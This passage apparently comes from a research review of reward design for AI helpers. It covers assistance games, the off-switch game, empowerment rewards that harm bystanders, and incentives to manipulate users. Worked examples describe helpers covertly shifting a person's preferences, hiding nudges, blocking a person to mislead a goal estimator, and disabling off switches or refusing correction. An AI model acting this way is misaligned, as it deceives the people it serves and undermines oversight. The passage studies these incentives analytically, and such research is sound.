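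*Human irrationality*, a 2021 paper by Chan, Critch and Dragan, compares the damage from a person's biases with the damage from ignoring them. The loss from treating everyone as Boltzmann-rational was much greater than the differences between kinds of irrational people when the helper knew which kind it was helping. An irrational person can be easy to understand if the helper knows how they are irrational.

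One of their examples is a person who looks only a few steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward because they haven't noticed a better one further off. Suppose the nearby reward is four steps away and worth 1, and the distant one is eight steps away and worth 10. A far-sighted person with a discount factor of 0.9 would choose the nearby reward only if the distant one were worth less than about 1.5. A helper that assumes the person is far-sighted will therefore greatly underestimate the distant reward's value to them, and won't help them reach it.

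*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) examines what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person was choosing from. For example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes they saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

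Freedman and colleagues simulated people who demonstrated routes through grids containing lava, and gave the robot an incorrect set of the routes the person could have chosen. The table shows how much the robot lost on average compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. A negative number means the error helped.

| Routes the robot thought possible | Could the person take the best route? | Average loss |
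|---|---|---|
| only some of the person's | yes | 0.04 |
| all of the person's and others | yes | −0.04 |
| some of the person's and others | yes | −0.001 |
| all of the person's and others | no | 0.228 |
| some of the person's and others | no | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero in every row. The high average in the last row comes from a few very large losses, the worst of which was 24.7. The first two rows cancel exactly because swapping the person's options with the robot's turns a case of one kind into a case of the other. Each row had only 24 cases, with randomly chosen options, so the table shows what can happen but not how often it would happen with real people. In a further test of a more natural mistake, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and the robot lost 0.666.

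The disasters occur when the person has only bad options and picks the best of them, but the robot thinks better options were available and the person chose the worst. Suppose a person can choose only between routes with 10 and 12 squares of lava, and takes the one with 10. The robot thinks the options had 0, 5 and 10 squares. Assume that each square adds 0.2 to a route's reward if the person likes lava and subtracts 0.2 if they dislike it, that $\beta$ is 1, and that the robot starts out considering both equally likely. After seeing the choice, the robot is 88 per cent sure that the person likes lava. If it had known the real options, it would have put the probability at 40 per cent.

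Freedman and colleagues suggest that the robot should assume a large set of options. In this example, adding the 12-square route to the robot's set reduces its confidence from 88 to 80 per cent, so the advice helps but doesn't prevent the mistake. They also recommend that a robot fall back on a safe policy when someone does something it thought impossible. This works only if the person's choice reveals the error, and taking the 10-square route wouldn't have revealed it.

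### Committing to a guess or keeping both paths open

Even a modest error in the model can change what a helper should do. Suppose it can clear the path to the apple (goal A) in a way that blocks the path to the chair (goal B). This is worth 1 if the person wants A and −1 if they want B. Leaving both paths open is worth 0.3 either way. If $p$ is the probability of A, the helper should commit when

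$$p - (1-p) > 0.3, \qquad \text{that is, when } p > 0.65$$

After the one step that raised the probability of the apple to 0.727, committing is worth 0.45, so the helper clears the path. That figure assumed that a person who wanted the chair would take the step with probability 0.3. If the true probability is 0.5, the right figure is

$$P(A \mid \text{step}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = 0.615$$

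Committing is then worth only 0.23, so the helper should have left both paths open. Committing becomes the better choice once the true probability is above 0.43.

Whether more evidence would help depends on how wrong the model is. If people who want the chair actually take such steps with probability 0.5, a second such step raises the correct probability of the apple to 0.719, which makes committing the right choice. But suppose a table blocks the direct way to the chair, so that people who want it take such steps with probability 0.9. Each step is then slight evidence for the chair. After ten steps, the helper is more than 99.99 per cent sure that the person wants the apple, when the correct probability is 24 per cent.

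### Asking and deferring

The helper in this example already acts on the whole posterior, its probabilities for every goal after seeing the evidence. A helper that acted only on its best guess would commit whenever that guess had a probability above 0.5, including at 0.615. Using the whole posterior therefore prevents some mistakes, but it can't correct a posterior that is wrong.

The helper could also ask. If the person answers truthfully, it can clear the path if they want A and leave both open if they want B. Compared with committing straight away, asking improves the outcome by $1.3(1-p)$. After the first step this gain is 0.35, enough to justify some annoyance. After ten steps the helper is so confident that it values the answer at only 0.00007, so it won't ask if asking has even a tiny downside, even when it is wrong about what the person wants.

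Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Abbeel and Dragan proposed a more general approach in 2016, the *assistance game*, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and a robot share the person's reward function, but only the person knows what it is. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes how the person's behaviour becomes evidence of what they value, so the robot has a reason to remain uncertain and keep learning. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) sets out the usual formal version, in which both players know the initial probability of each goal in a set $\Theta$. The robot updates these probabilities after each of the person's actions, and the update depends on the policy it expects the person to follow.

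This is still an inferred-utility reward, but it depends on what the person really wants, and the robot plans for the possibility of learning more about that. *AssistanceZero* (2025) argues that this removes incentives for deception that arise when a system learns from human approval, because deceiving the person doesn't change their true reward.

The *off-switch game* applies the idea to deferring. A robot can act, switch itself off or let the person decide. If acting is worth 1 when the person wants A and −1 when they want B, and switching off is worth 0, acting is worth $2p - 1$. If the robot defers to a person who makes the wrong decision with probability $\varepsilon$, the result is worth

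$$p(1-\varepsilon) - (1-p)\varepsilon = p - \varepsilon$$

Deferring is therefore better than acting whenever $\varepsilon < 1 - p$. A robot that is 72.7 per cent sure will defer to anyone who makes fewer than 27 mistakes in 100. After ten misleading steps, it will defer only to someone who makes fewer than about one mistake in 18,000.

This agrees with more general results. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot never disables its off switch if the person is fully rational. If the person isn't fully rational, it proves that uncertainty is necessary to keep the robot from disabling the switch. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that a robot with another way to learn what the person wants might disable the switch before finding out. It also cites Carey's finding that a robot with the wrong initial beliefs about a person's values or rationality can still refuse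 correction.

An assistance game therefore needs a good model of the person as much as simpler methods do. *AssistanceZero* gives this as one reason researchers have rarely used assistance games to train AI assistants, since the models in earlier work can differ greatly from real people. The model may also go out of date. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that much earlier work on reward inference assumes a fixed policy, but a person's behavior changes while they are still learning a task.

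### When the true goal is not in the model

All of these remedies help the helper choose only between goals it has already considered. Suppose the person wants a telephone on the wall, which isn't in $\Theta$. Its initial probability is zero, and Bayes' rule only rescales that probability, so it stays at zero whatever the person does. The probabilities of the apple and the chair still add up to one. Asking "apple or chair?" doesn't help either, because the helper has no way to interpret the answer "neither".

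Deferring to the person fails less obviously. Suppose the robot starts to clear the path to the apple and the person stops it, so it tries the path to the chair and the person stops it again. If the robot expects people to make the wrong decision 10 per cent of the time, the two interventions together have probability $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$ under either goal, so its beliefs about the goal return to where they started. It treats one of the interventions as a mistake, and its probabilities give no sign that both paths were wrong.

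A designer could include a hypothesis for "something else", under which the person would stop both attempts with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. If the probability of this hypothesis starts at 5 per cent, it rises to 32 per cent after the second intervention. That gives the robot a reason to stop and ask an open question, but does not show how to help the person. The goal-inferring helper that got stuck in Du and colleagues' grid had no such hypothesis.

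*The Specification Trap* (2025) extends the objection. A robot in an assistance game assumes that a person has a utility function and is uncertain about which one it is. If the person's preferences conflict or are only partly formed, no element of $\Theta$ describes them, however large $\Theta$ is. This matters most for large decisions that people haven't thought through. A utility function is a reasonable description of simple preferences, such as wanting an apple.

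### What empowerment still assumes

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* presents empowerment as a way around these problems. According to the paper, the approach needs no model of the human, and its only structural assumption is that the person takes actions in the environment. This is largely fair with respect to goals, since a helper with this reward would clear the way to the telephone as readily as to the apple.

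But the networks that the method trains on a person's past behaviour are effectively a model of that person. If the person injures a leg, the networks will overestimate what the person can do until enough new data arrive. The paper also assumes that the person and the helper observe the same state, although a person may not know that a door is unlocked.

Maximised empowerment counts an unlocked door as an option even if the person doesn't know about it. Effective empowerment mostly avoids this error because it is based on what the person actually does, and someone who doesn't know about the door never goes through it. However, it can underestimate the options of a person who has already decided what to do. Both measures also depend on the horizon, the setting that led the helper to block the corridor in the dead-end experiment.

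Leaving out the goal therefore removes the errors in the first row of the table, and usually those in the second, but not those in the other four. It also removes a way to notice failure, because a helper that infers goals can find that the person's behaviour doesn't fit any goal on its list. If an empowerment helper gives someone many options they don't want, that person's behaviour may still fit its model perfectly.

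### How well language models infer what users want

Language models face the same problem when a user leaves out part of a request. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026) cites earlier research in which 80 per cent of users asked follow-up questions and might change or omit information. Its test includes requests that make sense only given something said much earlier in the conversation.

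*CUPID* (2025) measured how accurately models could infer a user's preference for a new request from earlier sessions with the same user. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of inferred points that are correct with the share of true points that the model found. If a user's preference has three points and a model lists four, two of them correct, the model scores 57 per cent. No model scored above 60 per cent, and most scored below 50. Reasoning models did better than others. Most models did well when a user's preferences had changed over time, although the researchers had expected this to be difficult.

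The researchers also read 100 of the worst answers, half from DeepSeek-R1 and half from Llama 3.1 405B. Some looked at the wrong sessions or drew only shallow conclusions, and others included preferences without clear evidence, perhaps reflecting the model's own assumptions. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to how newer ones would perform. The errors resemble those of simpler helpers, and inventing a preference from one's own assumptions is close to projection.

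Measuring this ability is difficult because a model can sometimes give the right answer without inferring anything. In *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026), multiple-choice questions about things a user disliked were too easy because the three wrong options often had something in common, which made the right one stand out. The researchers recommend judging the model's free-form responses instead. They also had people answer 200 of the questions to check that a careful reader could infer the preferences from the conversations.

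These tests mostly give the model the evidence and check what it infers. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) instead tests whether a model can get the evidence itself. The simulated user reveals preferences only when the model asks, so the model has to decide what to ask and when. Like the helper after ten misleading steps, a model that has already invented a preference is badly placed to do this, because the more confident it is in its guess, the less useful a question seems.

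## Effects on people whom the reward leaves out

Most of the helpers described so far serve one person, the *user*, and their reward depends only on that person. Such a helper can know exactly what its user wants and still harm a *bystander*, meaning anyone else its actions affect.

Suppose a helper stands in front of a user who is stuck in a corner. A bystander is in a narrow hallway nearby, and a box is next to the way out. The helper can do nothing, step aside, or push the box across the hallway while moving. The table gives the number of cells each person can then reach and the resulting empowerment in bits.

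| Helper's action | User | Bystander |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2 cells (1 bit) | 8 cells (3 bits) |
| Step aside | 8 cells (3 bits) | 8 cells (3 bits) |
| Push the box | 9 cells (3.17 bits) | 2 cells (1 bit) |

A helper rewarded for the user's empowerment pushes the box. The user gains 0.17 bits of empowerment compared with the helper stepping aside, and the bystander loses 2 bits.

Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, raised this problem with caregiving in mind. Carers often want to improve a person's general independence, which makes empowerment an attractive reward. Earlier work on empowerment assumed one helper and one person, but relatives and other carers are usually present too.

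### Measuring what the bystander loses

*Bystander disempowerment* is the drop in a bystander's effective empowerment relative to what it would have been with a reference helper:

$$D = \mathcal{E}_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathcal{E}_B(\pi_A)$$

Here $\pi_A$ is the policy of the helper under test and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy of the reference helper, which acts at random in the experiments. In the example, a random helper takes each of the three actions a third of the time and leaves the bystander with 2.33 bits on average. The helper that pushes the box leaves the bystander with 1 bit, so $D$ is 1.33.

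The researchers' theoretical result is that disempowerment arises when a helper systematically picks actions that increase the user's empowerment at the bystander's expense. For a single decision, a short derivation shows why. Let $w(a)$ be how many times more often the helper takes action $a$ than the reference helper does. The average of $w$ under the reference policy is 1, so

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\mathcal{E}_B] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w\,\mathcal{E}_B] = -\,\text{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(w, \mathcal{E}_B)$$

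A helper rewarded for the user's empowerment favours whatever actions increase it. The bystander loses if those actions tend to leave the bystander with less empowerment. This can happen even if the two people's goals don't conflict. In the example, the user might want to sit in the corner and the bystander might want to go outside.

This condition nearly restates the harm, and a designer can't use it to predict whether a particular house or office will meet it. It also doesn't establish whether the bystander minds. Someone whose goal is inside the blocked hallway loses empowerment but nothing they want, just as the woman who had already made up her mind could lose three of her four moves without noticing.

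### How often it happens

To test whether trained helpers behave this way, the researchers built Disempower-Grid, a set of small simulated worlds with walls, boxes, a user, a bystander and a helper. The user and the bystander each earned a reward only for reaching their own assigned goal. The researchers trained these two first, alongside a helper that acted at random. They then froze the user's and bystander's policies and trained the helper without giving it either goal.

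The first experiments used layouts designed by hand. In each, the user started trapped in a corner, and a hallway was wide enough for only one person at a time. The experiments tested four kinds of helper, each with four rewards based on the user's empowerment or choice.

| What the helper could do | What happened |
|---|---|
| Push and pull boxes next to it | It pushed a box across the hallway exit and never pulled it back |
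| Push boxes but not pull them | It helped the user less, but the bystander lost about as much |
| Move any box from a distance | The bystander lost empowerment although the helper had no body to stand in the way |
| Also freeze the bystander for four steps | It froze the bystander more often as training went on |

The bystander's loss was statistically significant with every helper and every reward. In the first layout, the user would have gained just as much if the helper had moved aside and left the box alone. The reward was the same either way, so the helper had no reason to prefer the harmless action. It also had no reason to go back for the box, though it could have done so without any loss to the user.

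The second row matters for safety measures that limit what a robot can do. Taking away the ability to pull boxes reduced the help but left the harm roughly unchanged. It also made some of the harm permanent, because a box pushed against a wall stays there.

Hand-designed layouts can show that disempowerment is possible but not how common it is, so the researchers generated 400 grids of five by five cells and tested helpers at four levels of capability. One type of helper inferred the user's goal, and the other increased the user's empowerment. Disempowerment occurred in 27 to 96 per cent of the layouts, depending on the helper's capability and reward.

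The highest rate, 96 per cent under goal inference, and the lowest, 27 per cent under empowerment, both came from helpers that could freeze the bystander. The random reference helper was the same for both, so it can't account for the difference. One possible explanation is that a helper that has inferred where the user is going can keep the bystander off that route by freezing them at the right moment, while a helper rewarded for keeping every direction open to the user gains less from freezing, because a frozen person is an obstacle to anyone who might want to go past. The two percentages don't test this explanation.

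Yang and colleagues first described the problem as a side effect of optimising for one person's empowerment. The comparison with goal inference suggests that it is broader. A reward based on the user's goals can also harm people it leaves out, and at this level of capability it did so far more often than a reward based on the user's options. A helper that knows what the user wants can tell which actions are useful to the user, but that knowledge gives it no reason to avoid actions that trap somebody else.

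A further test produced a much higher rate for empowerment. The researchers made 110 versions of the first hand-designed layout by moving the keys and goals, and the bystander lost empowerment in 106 of them. All four exceptions had the goal in the hallway, where it prevented the helper from pushing the box across. The rate was so high because the walls, boxes and starting positions never changed, and they had been chosen to include a bottleneck. An empowerment helper ignores goals, so moving them gave it nearly the same problem 110 times. The result shows that the harm doesn't depend on what the two people want, but the generated grids give a much better estimate of how common the harm is.

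A five-by-five grid has few alternative routes, so one misplaced box does more damage there than it would in an open-plan office, though homes also have many doorways and narrow halls. The simulated people had fixed policies, learned alongside a helper that acted randomly, so they couldn't adapt to one that kept blocking the same exit. A real bystander would complain or move the box. The small grid and the fixed policies probably both make the harm look more common than it would be in practice.

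The random reference helper can have the opposite effect. In the example, it pushes the box a third of the time, which leaves the bystander with 2.33 bits. A helper that pushed the box a quarter of the time would leave the bystander with 2.5 bits. This counts as an improvement, although the bystander would have had 3 bits if the helper had done nothing. When the helper can freeze people, the random helper can too, which lowers the standard further.

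### Assistants built around one user

Assistants based on language models affect bystanders through information more often than through physical objects. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed 58 studies of assistants built around one person that came to involve others. They call the underlying design the *single-user assumption*. For example, the usual format for conversations with a language model puts everything people say to it under a single "user" role. Training on human preferences also commonly reduces everyone's feedback to one score, without representing people's different aims and authority.

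Other people can become involved directly, by sharing the assistant, or indirectly, when their speech or personal details end up in its context. The consequences Chen and colleagues describe include assistants revealing one user's stored data to another, or allowing sensitive inferences about people who never used them.

An assistant may also mistake a third person's speech for the user's, which would harm the user under an inferred-utility reward. Suppose the user is waiting silently for the assistant to open the door, and a bystander says, "Leave it shut, I'm cold." An assistant that attributes every remark to the user would conclude that the user wants the door shut, and would follow the bystander's wishes even though they have no weight in its reward.

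The review can't show how often such things happen, because it included only studies that connected the involvement of other people to an identifiable risk. The reviewers excluded 65 studies at the last stage for not doing this. They accepted anticipated risks if the study gave reasons for them. The review therefore lists ways in which assistants can affect bystanders, most of which have no equivalent in a grid of boxes. Few everyday assistants have a reward for empowerment, so the review is evidence about leaving people out of a design in general.

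### Rewarding the helper for both people's empowerment

The obvious remedy is to put the bystander into the reward. The researchers tested a *joint empowerment* objective, which adds the two people's empowerment together:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{E}}^{U+B}(s) = I(A^U; S^U \mid s) + I(A^B; S^B \mid s)$$

Each term is the mutual information between a person's actions and their own later state. The calculation assumes that both people choose their actions uniformly at random. As a result, a person does not get a low score for having already decided where to go, but the calculation also counts moves that the person would never make.

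In the 106 layouts where the original helper had harmed the bystander, the joint objective mostly stopped the harm. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of these layouts and didn't change significantly in the other 48 per cent. An appendix reverses these counts, with 51 layouts showing a gain and 55 not. Where the bystander's empowerment rose, it ended up only about 2 per cent higher than with a random helper.

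A helper with the joint objective significantly reduced the user's reward and significantly increased the bystander's, compared with a helper that considered only the user. The bystander's gain surprised the researchers, who had expected the joint objective to fail to protect the bystander. They conclude that it may not be a good objective for a helper whose main job is to assist the user. In their 2025 conference abstract, Yang and colleagues had said that their extensions of empowerment let an assistant empower one person without harming another, but they did not mention the reduction in the user's reward.

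How serious the user's loss is depends on what it is compared with. In the original layout, the user and the bystander both still did better than with a random helper, so the user lost only part of the help. Some of the lost help had come from blocking someone else's way out. A carer who refused to lock up a patient's relatives would also be less useful to the patient by this measure. But the first layout offered a way to help the user without harming anyone, so some of the loss may have been avoidable.

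### Where the joint objective came from

The researchers credit the joint objective to a 2020 paper, *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*. That paper uses the same name for a different quantity:

$$\mathcal{E}^J(s) = \max_{p(a^1, \dots, a^n)} I(A^1, \dots, A^n; S' \mid s)$$

Joint empowerment treats the whole group as one agent and measures how much its combined actions could affect the next state. Suppose two people each have a button, and a lamp lights up when exactly one of them presses. Together they control the lamp completely, which gives them 1 bit of joint empowerment. But if each presses at random half the time, neither can affect the chance that the lamp lights up, so their separate empowerments sum to zero. A group can also have high joint empowerment when one member is free and another is trapped, because the free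 member's options are enough to raise it.

These differences mattered little in the original experiments, where joint empowerment was added to a task reward that all the agents shared. In one task, three agents had to spread out over three landmarks without colliding. With joint empowerment, they succeeded in 96 per cent of episodes, compared with 81 per cent for a standard method, and collisions fell from 53 to 13 per cent. Simulated cars at junctions also collided less than half as often. The results are good evidence that joint empowerment helps a team to coordinate, but they provide no evidence about bystanders because all the agents had the same goal.

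A closer precedent is a robot that crosses a crowd. Van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof (2020), in *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded a robot both for its own task and for the empowerment of the people around it:

$$R = (1-\beta)\,\hat{I}_{\text{people}} + \beta\, R_{\text{task}}$$

They set $\beta$ to 0.25, so the people's empowerment had three times the weight of the task. The task reward already included penalties for collisions and for coming uncomfortably close. In simulations with five people, they compared this robot with one trained by an earlier method that had similar penalties but no empowerment term, and with a robot that the simulated people couldn't see.

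| Robot | Robot's travel time (s) | People's travel time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method | 10.6 | 10.7 |
| With people's empowerment | 10.9 | 9.1 |
| Invisible to people | 11.5 | 9.1 |

The earlier robot had learned that people would get out of its way. The empowerment robot let them pass, and they arrived as quickly as people who didn't know a robot was there. Its own trip took 0.3 seconds longer, but it saved each of the five people 1.6 seconds and moved more smoothly. Thirty volunteers, who each controlled one of the simulated people, gave it the highest ratings for social behaviour.

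Protecting people only briefly delayed the robot here because the conflict was short. Once the robot has waited for someone to cross, everybody can go where they like. In the grids, the box stayed in the hallway, and its position sometimes affected the user's route. The robot in the crowd gave up some of its own time, which its owner may not mind, while the helper in the grid gave up some of its user's reward. All the simulated people in the crowd followed the same rule for avoiding collisions, so the study provides little evidence about people who hesitate or change direction.

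### How much each person should count

Van der Heiden and colleagues chose their weight because it gave good results for success and for keeping a comfortable distance. Choosing a weight this way is sensible for tuning a robot, but it doesn't settle how much a bystander's options should count against a user's. The update rule they print for training leaves the weight out and adds the two rewards.

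In the example with the box, the helper steps aside even if it gives the bystander's empowerment a very small weight. Pushing the box gives the user 0.17 bits more than stepping aside does but takes 2 bits from the bystander, so any weight above 0.085 is enough. If the helper can't step aside and must either push the box or do nothing, pushing gives the user 2.17 bits and still takes 2 from the bystander, so a helper that weights the two people equally will trap the bystander to free the user.

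Adding empowerments already gives some protection to people with few options. Empowerment in these worlds is the logarithm of the number of reachable cells, so the sum is the logarithm of the product of the two people's cell counts. Doing nothing gives a product of $2 \times 8 = 16$, and pushing the box gives $9 \times 2 = 18$. Halving one person's cells is acceptable only if the other person's cells at least double, which is easy when the other person has very few, as the user does here.

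Equal weights can also work against the person the helper is meant to assist. Suppose the helper can open only one of two gates. The first would let a user in a wheelchair reach four cells instead of two within the horizon, a gain of 1 bit. The second would let a bystander who walks quickly reach 16 instead of four, a gain of 2 bits. A helper that weights both people equally opens the second gate. People who need assistance often have fewer actions available or take longer to carry them out, so this could happen regularly.

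The number of bystanders also matters. If opening a door gives the user 2 bits but takes 0.1 bits from each of 25 passers-by, the total falls by 0.5 bits, so the helper leaves the door shut. Giving the user a higher weight would fix this case, but it would also make the helper more likely to trap a single bystander. The researchers also object on practical grounds that a helper would have to know what actions each bystander could take. A robot might learn this about a family, but it could hardly do so for everyone on a pavement.

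A designer could instead replace the weight with a limit. The helper would do whatever is best for the user, provided that the bystander ends up no worse off than if the helper had done nothing. In the example, this rules out pushing the box and allows stepping aside. If stepping aside is impossible, the user stays in the corner, even if pushing the box would harm the bystander only slightly. Heitzig and Potham mention such a limit, under which people's long-term power must not fall, and warn that it may be impossible to satisfy. Their main proposal, the aggregate that gives less weight to people who already have more power, avoids this problem, but a designer must still choose how much less weight those people get.

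Inferred-utility rewards require the same choice. A helper that cares about both people would maximise something like

$$R = w_U\, \hat{r}_U + w_B\, \hat{r}_B$$

and the two estimates are hard to compare, because behaviour reveals little about how strongly a person prefers something. A person with very large estimated rewards could outweigh everyone else. Heitzig and Potham point out that their measure avoids this, because the capability to attain any one goal always lies between 0 and 1. Bits of empowerment are also comparable in this limited sense, although the gates show that equal numbers of bits needn't matter equally to two people.

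None of these weights covers harm that the user does with the helper's assistance. A helper might give the user a key that also locks the bystander's door. If the helper's model of the world includes that door, being able to lock it counts as an extra option for the user. Heitzig and Potham expect a robot with their reward to be especially reluctant to hand over the means to harm others, but they leave the study of people's power over one another to future work.

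## Whether these rewards encourage manipulation

A helper can also harm the person its reward covers by changing that person to suit the reward. In the door example, one helper left the door shut until the person gave up and sat down, and it earned its reward for satisfying a wish it had caused. Such a change in what someone wants is called a *preference shift*. Teachers and friends cause preference shifts too, so whether the helper manipulated the person depends on how manipulation is defined.

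### What counts as manipulation

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, found that existing definitions draw on four features:

1. Incentive: the system earns more reward in training if it changes the person's behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
2. Intent: the system behaves as though it plans how its influence will serve its objective, and doesn't just influence the person by accident.
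3. Covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
4. Harm: the person would have been better off without the influence.

On the strictest reading, manipulation involves incentive, intent, harm and covertness. Each is awkward to use in a definition. A system may have an incentive to manipulate and never learn to act on it. Intent is hard to measure in a neural network, although one sign would be that a system changes its tactics whenever it must to keep its influence. Harm requires a judgement about which changes are bad for someone. Carroll, Chan and colleagues regard covertness as a likely prerequisite, because influence that people know about is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't.

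The helper at the door could do any of these things. If it tells the person that the apple is rotten, and this is true and relevant, it is informing them. If it argues openly that they would be more comfortable in the chair, it is persuading them. If it helps them lose their taste for sweet things at their request, it is teaching them, and a teacher needs an incentive to change the pupil. If it won't open the door and the person knows it could, it is coercing them. If the person thinks the door is stuck and would have been happier with the apple, the helper is manipulating them.

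An agent can manipulate someone using only true statements. Carroll, Chan and colleagues give the example of someone who tells you about real, recent plane crashes to keep you from flying. They treat deception, which aims to create a false belief, as a special case of manipulation.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses a narrower definition, in which the system's objective must also be hidden. A person may see that a helper is recommending the chair without knowing that the helper gets more reward when people want chairs. Few users know what a product's designers trained it to maximise, so this condition is easy to meet.

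### From a reward to a changed person

The argument that these rewards encourage manipulation has four premises:

1. The helper's reward depends on the state of the modelled agent, such as her goals or habits.
2. The helper can change that state.
3. Changing it sometimes pays better than serving it as it is.
4. Training finds whatever pays better.

Suppose a woman wants A, which is worth 10 to her and which the helper can get for her with probability 0.4. If the helper nudges her, she will want B instead. B is worth 10 to her changed self, and the helper can get it with probability 0.9. If the helper's reward is her utility as she is when the outcome arrives, it expects

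$$\text{serve: } 0.4 \times 10 = 4, \qquad \text{nudge: } 0.9 \times 10 = 9$$

so it nudges her. If B was worth nothing to her beforehand, then by her original preferences the helper has replaced an expected 4 with 0.

The helper would nudge her even if she ended up valuing B less than she had valued A. B only has to be worth more than 4.44 to her afterwards, which is less than half of what A was worth to her before. The nudge doesn't have to be reliable either. If a failed nudge means the helper can no longer get A, nudging is still the better choice for the helper when it works more than 44 per cent of the time.

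Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse this structure over many steps. They extend the usual decision process so that the person's reward function depends on a state of mind $\theta_t$, which the system's actions can change. A system that always goes by the person's current view then maximises

$$\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t)$$

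In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob. The first exposure counts as −100, because Bob doesn't want it. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later exposure counts as +100. If the system plans more than two steps ahead, its best policy is to show him conspiracy theories every time. Carroll, Foote and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks have this objective even though no one chose it, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

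They also point out that the same mathematics can describe influence that seems welcome. If A is a cigarette and B is a walk, many people would call the nudge good advice. The figures of 9 and 4 therefore show that there is an incentive to change the woman, but not that the change harms her.

People's resistance to being nudged can give the helper a separate reason to hide what it is doing. Suppose the nudge works 40 per cent of the time if she can see what the helper is doing and 90 per cent of the time if she can't, and that, as before, the helper loses its chance of getting A if the nudge fails. An open nudge then has an expected reward of 3.6, which is less than the reward for serving her, while a hidden one has an expected reward of 8.1, which is more. The helper therefore has a reason to hide the nudge even though it has no preference for secrecy itself.

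### Control incentives

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a way to check a design for the first three premises before anyone trains it. The method uses a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows run from causes to effects. One node stands for the agent's decision, others for its utility, and the rest for other relevant variables. In one example, a system chooses posts to show a user. The posts affect the user's clicks directly, as the designers intend, but they also affect later clicks by changing the user's opinions. The designers don't want the system to get clicks by polarising people.

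The woman's helper has two similar routes to its reward:

$$\text{action} \to \text{what she gets} \to \text{reward}, \qquad \text{action} \to \text{what she wants} \to \text{reward}$$

An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable $X$ if it can affect its utility by way of $X$. To test for this, keep the agent's best decision and all its other effects, but give $X$ the value it would have had under some other decision $d$. There is an incentive if this changes the expected utility:

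$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U]$$

In the example, the best decision is to nudge, with an expected reward of 9. Suppose the chance of getting B is still 0.9, but she wants what she would have wanted if the helper had simply served her. She then wants A and places no value on B, so the helper's expected reward falls from 9 to 0, which means the entire reward depended on changing what she wants.

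A designer who knows only the arrows can still rule out a control incentive over $X$ if no path leads from the decision through $X$ to the utility. If there is such a path, a control incentive is possible, and whether one exists depends on the numbers. The agent must also be able to bring the change about. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticises a 2019 definition for including events that the agent has no feasible way to cause. For example, the woman's helper would do well if she had grown up wanting B, but it has no control incentive over her childhood because it cannot change it.

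*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome is instrumental in achieving its utility, and that intent and control incentives have the same conditions on the diagram. Cutting the path therefore removes both the intent and the control incentive, and designers have proposed several objectives that use this to remove the incentive to manipulate.

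The method depends on an accurate diagram. Someone has to decide that "what she wants" is one node and "what she believes" another, and a trained network may not separate the two. Carroll, Chan and colleagues noted in 2023 that nobody had yet applied these diagrams to language models.

### How a helper could raise each reward by changing the person

An inferred-utility reward leaves the helper two ways to manipulate. The helper can change the woman's goals, as in the example, in which case its estimate of what she wants will be correct. It can also leave her goals alone and influence the evidence it uses to estimate them.

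Suppose the helper infers whether she wants A or B with the same probabilities as in the room with the door, where she steps towards A with probability 0.8 if she wants A and 0.3 if she wants B. After two steps towards A, the probability that she wants A is 0.877, and helping her get it is worth $0.877 \times 4 = 3.5$. If the helper instead stands in her way, she has to take two steps in the other direction to get round it. If the estimate ignores the obstruction, the probability of B becomes 0.92. Helping her get B is then worth $0.92 \times 9 = 8.3$, and she ends up with B although she still wants A.

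This can't happen if the model behind the estimate is correct and takes the helper's own actions into account. Averaged over everything the helper might observe, its later estimate must then equal its present one:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(A \mid \text{evidence})\big] = P(A)$$

A helper that knew it had caused the detour would learn nothing from it. Manipulation can earn reward when the designer computes the reward with an estimator that interprets the woman's behaviour as if the helper weren't there. Reinforcement learning then rewards the helper for exploiting the estimator's mistake, whether or not the helper represents it as a mistake.

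An influence reward grows with the strength of the woman's reactions, so the helper gains by making her jumpier, more obedient, or more dependent on what it tells her. The honest speaker at the orchard would have earned nothing from a listener who could see the apples, so a speaker that could also move would gain by blocking her view.

The communication experiment ruled this out by rewarding only influence through symbols. Jaques and colleagues say that when agents are rewarded for influence through actions, whether they learn to cooperate may depend on the environment and on the balance between the influence and task rewards.

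A person's effective empowerment is lower once she has made up her mind, so a helper rewarded for it could get more reward by keeping her unsure, for instance by hiding which option is good. A helper rewarded for her maximised empowerment has no reason to do this.

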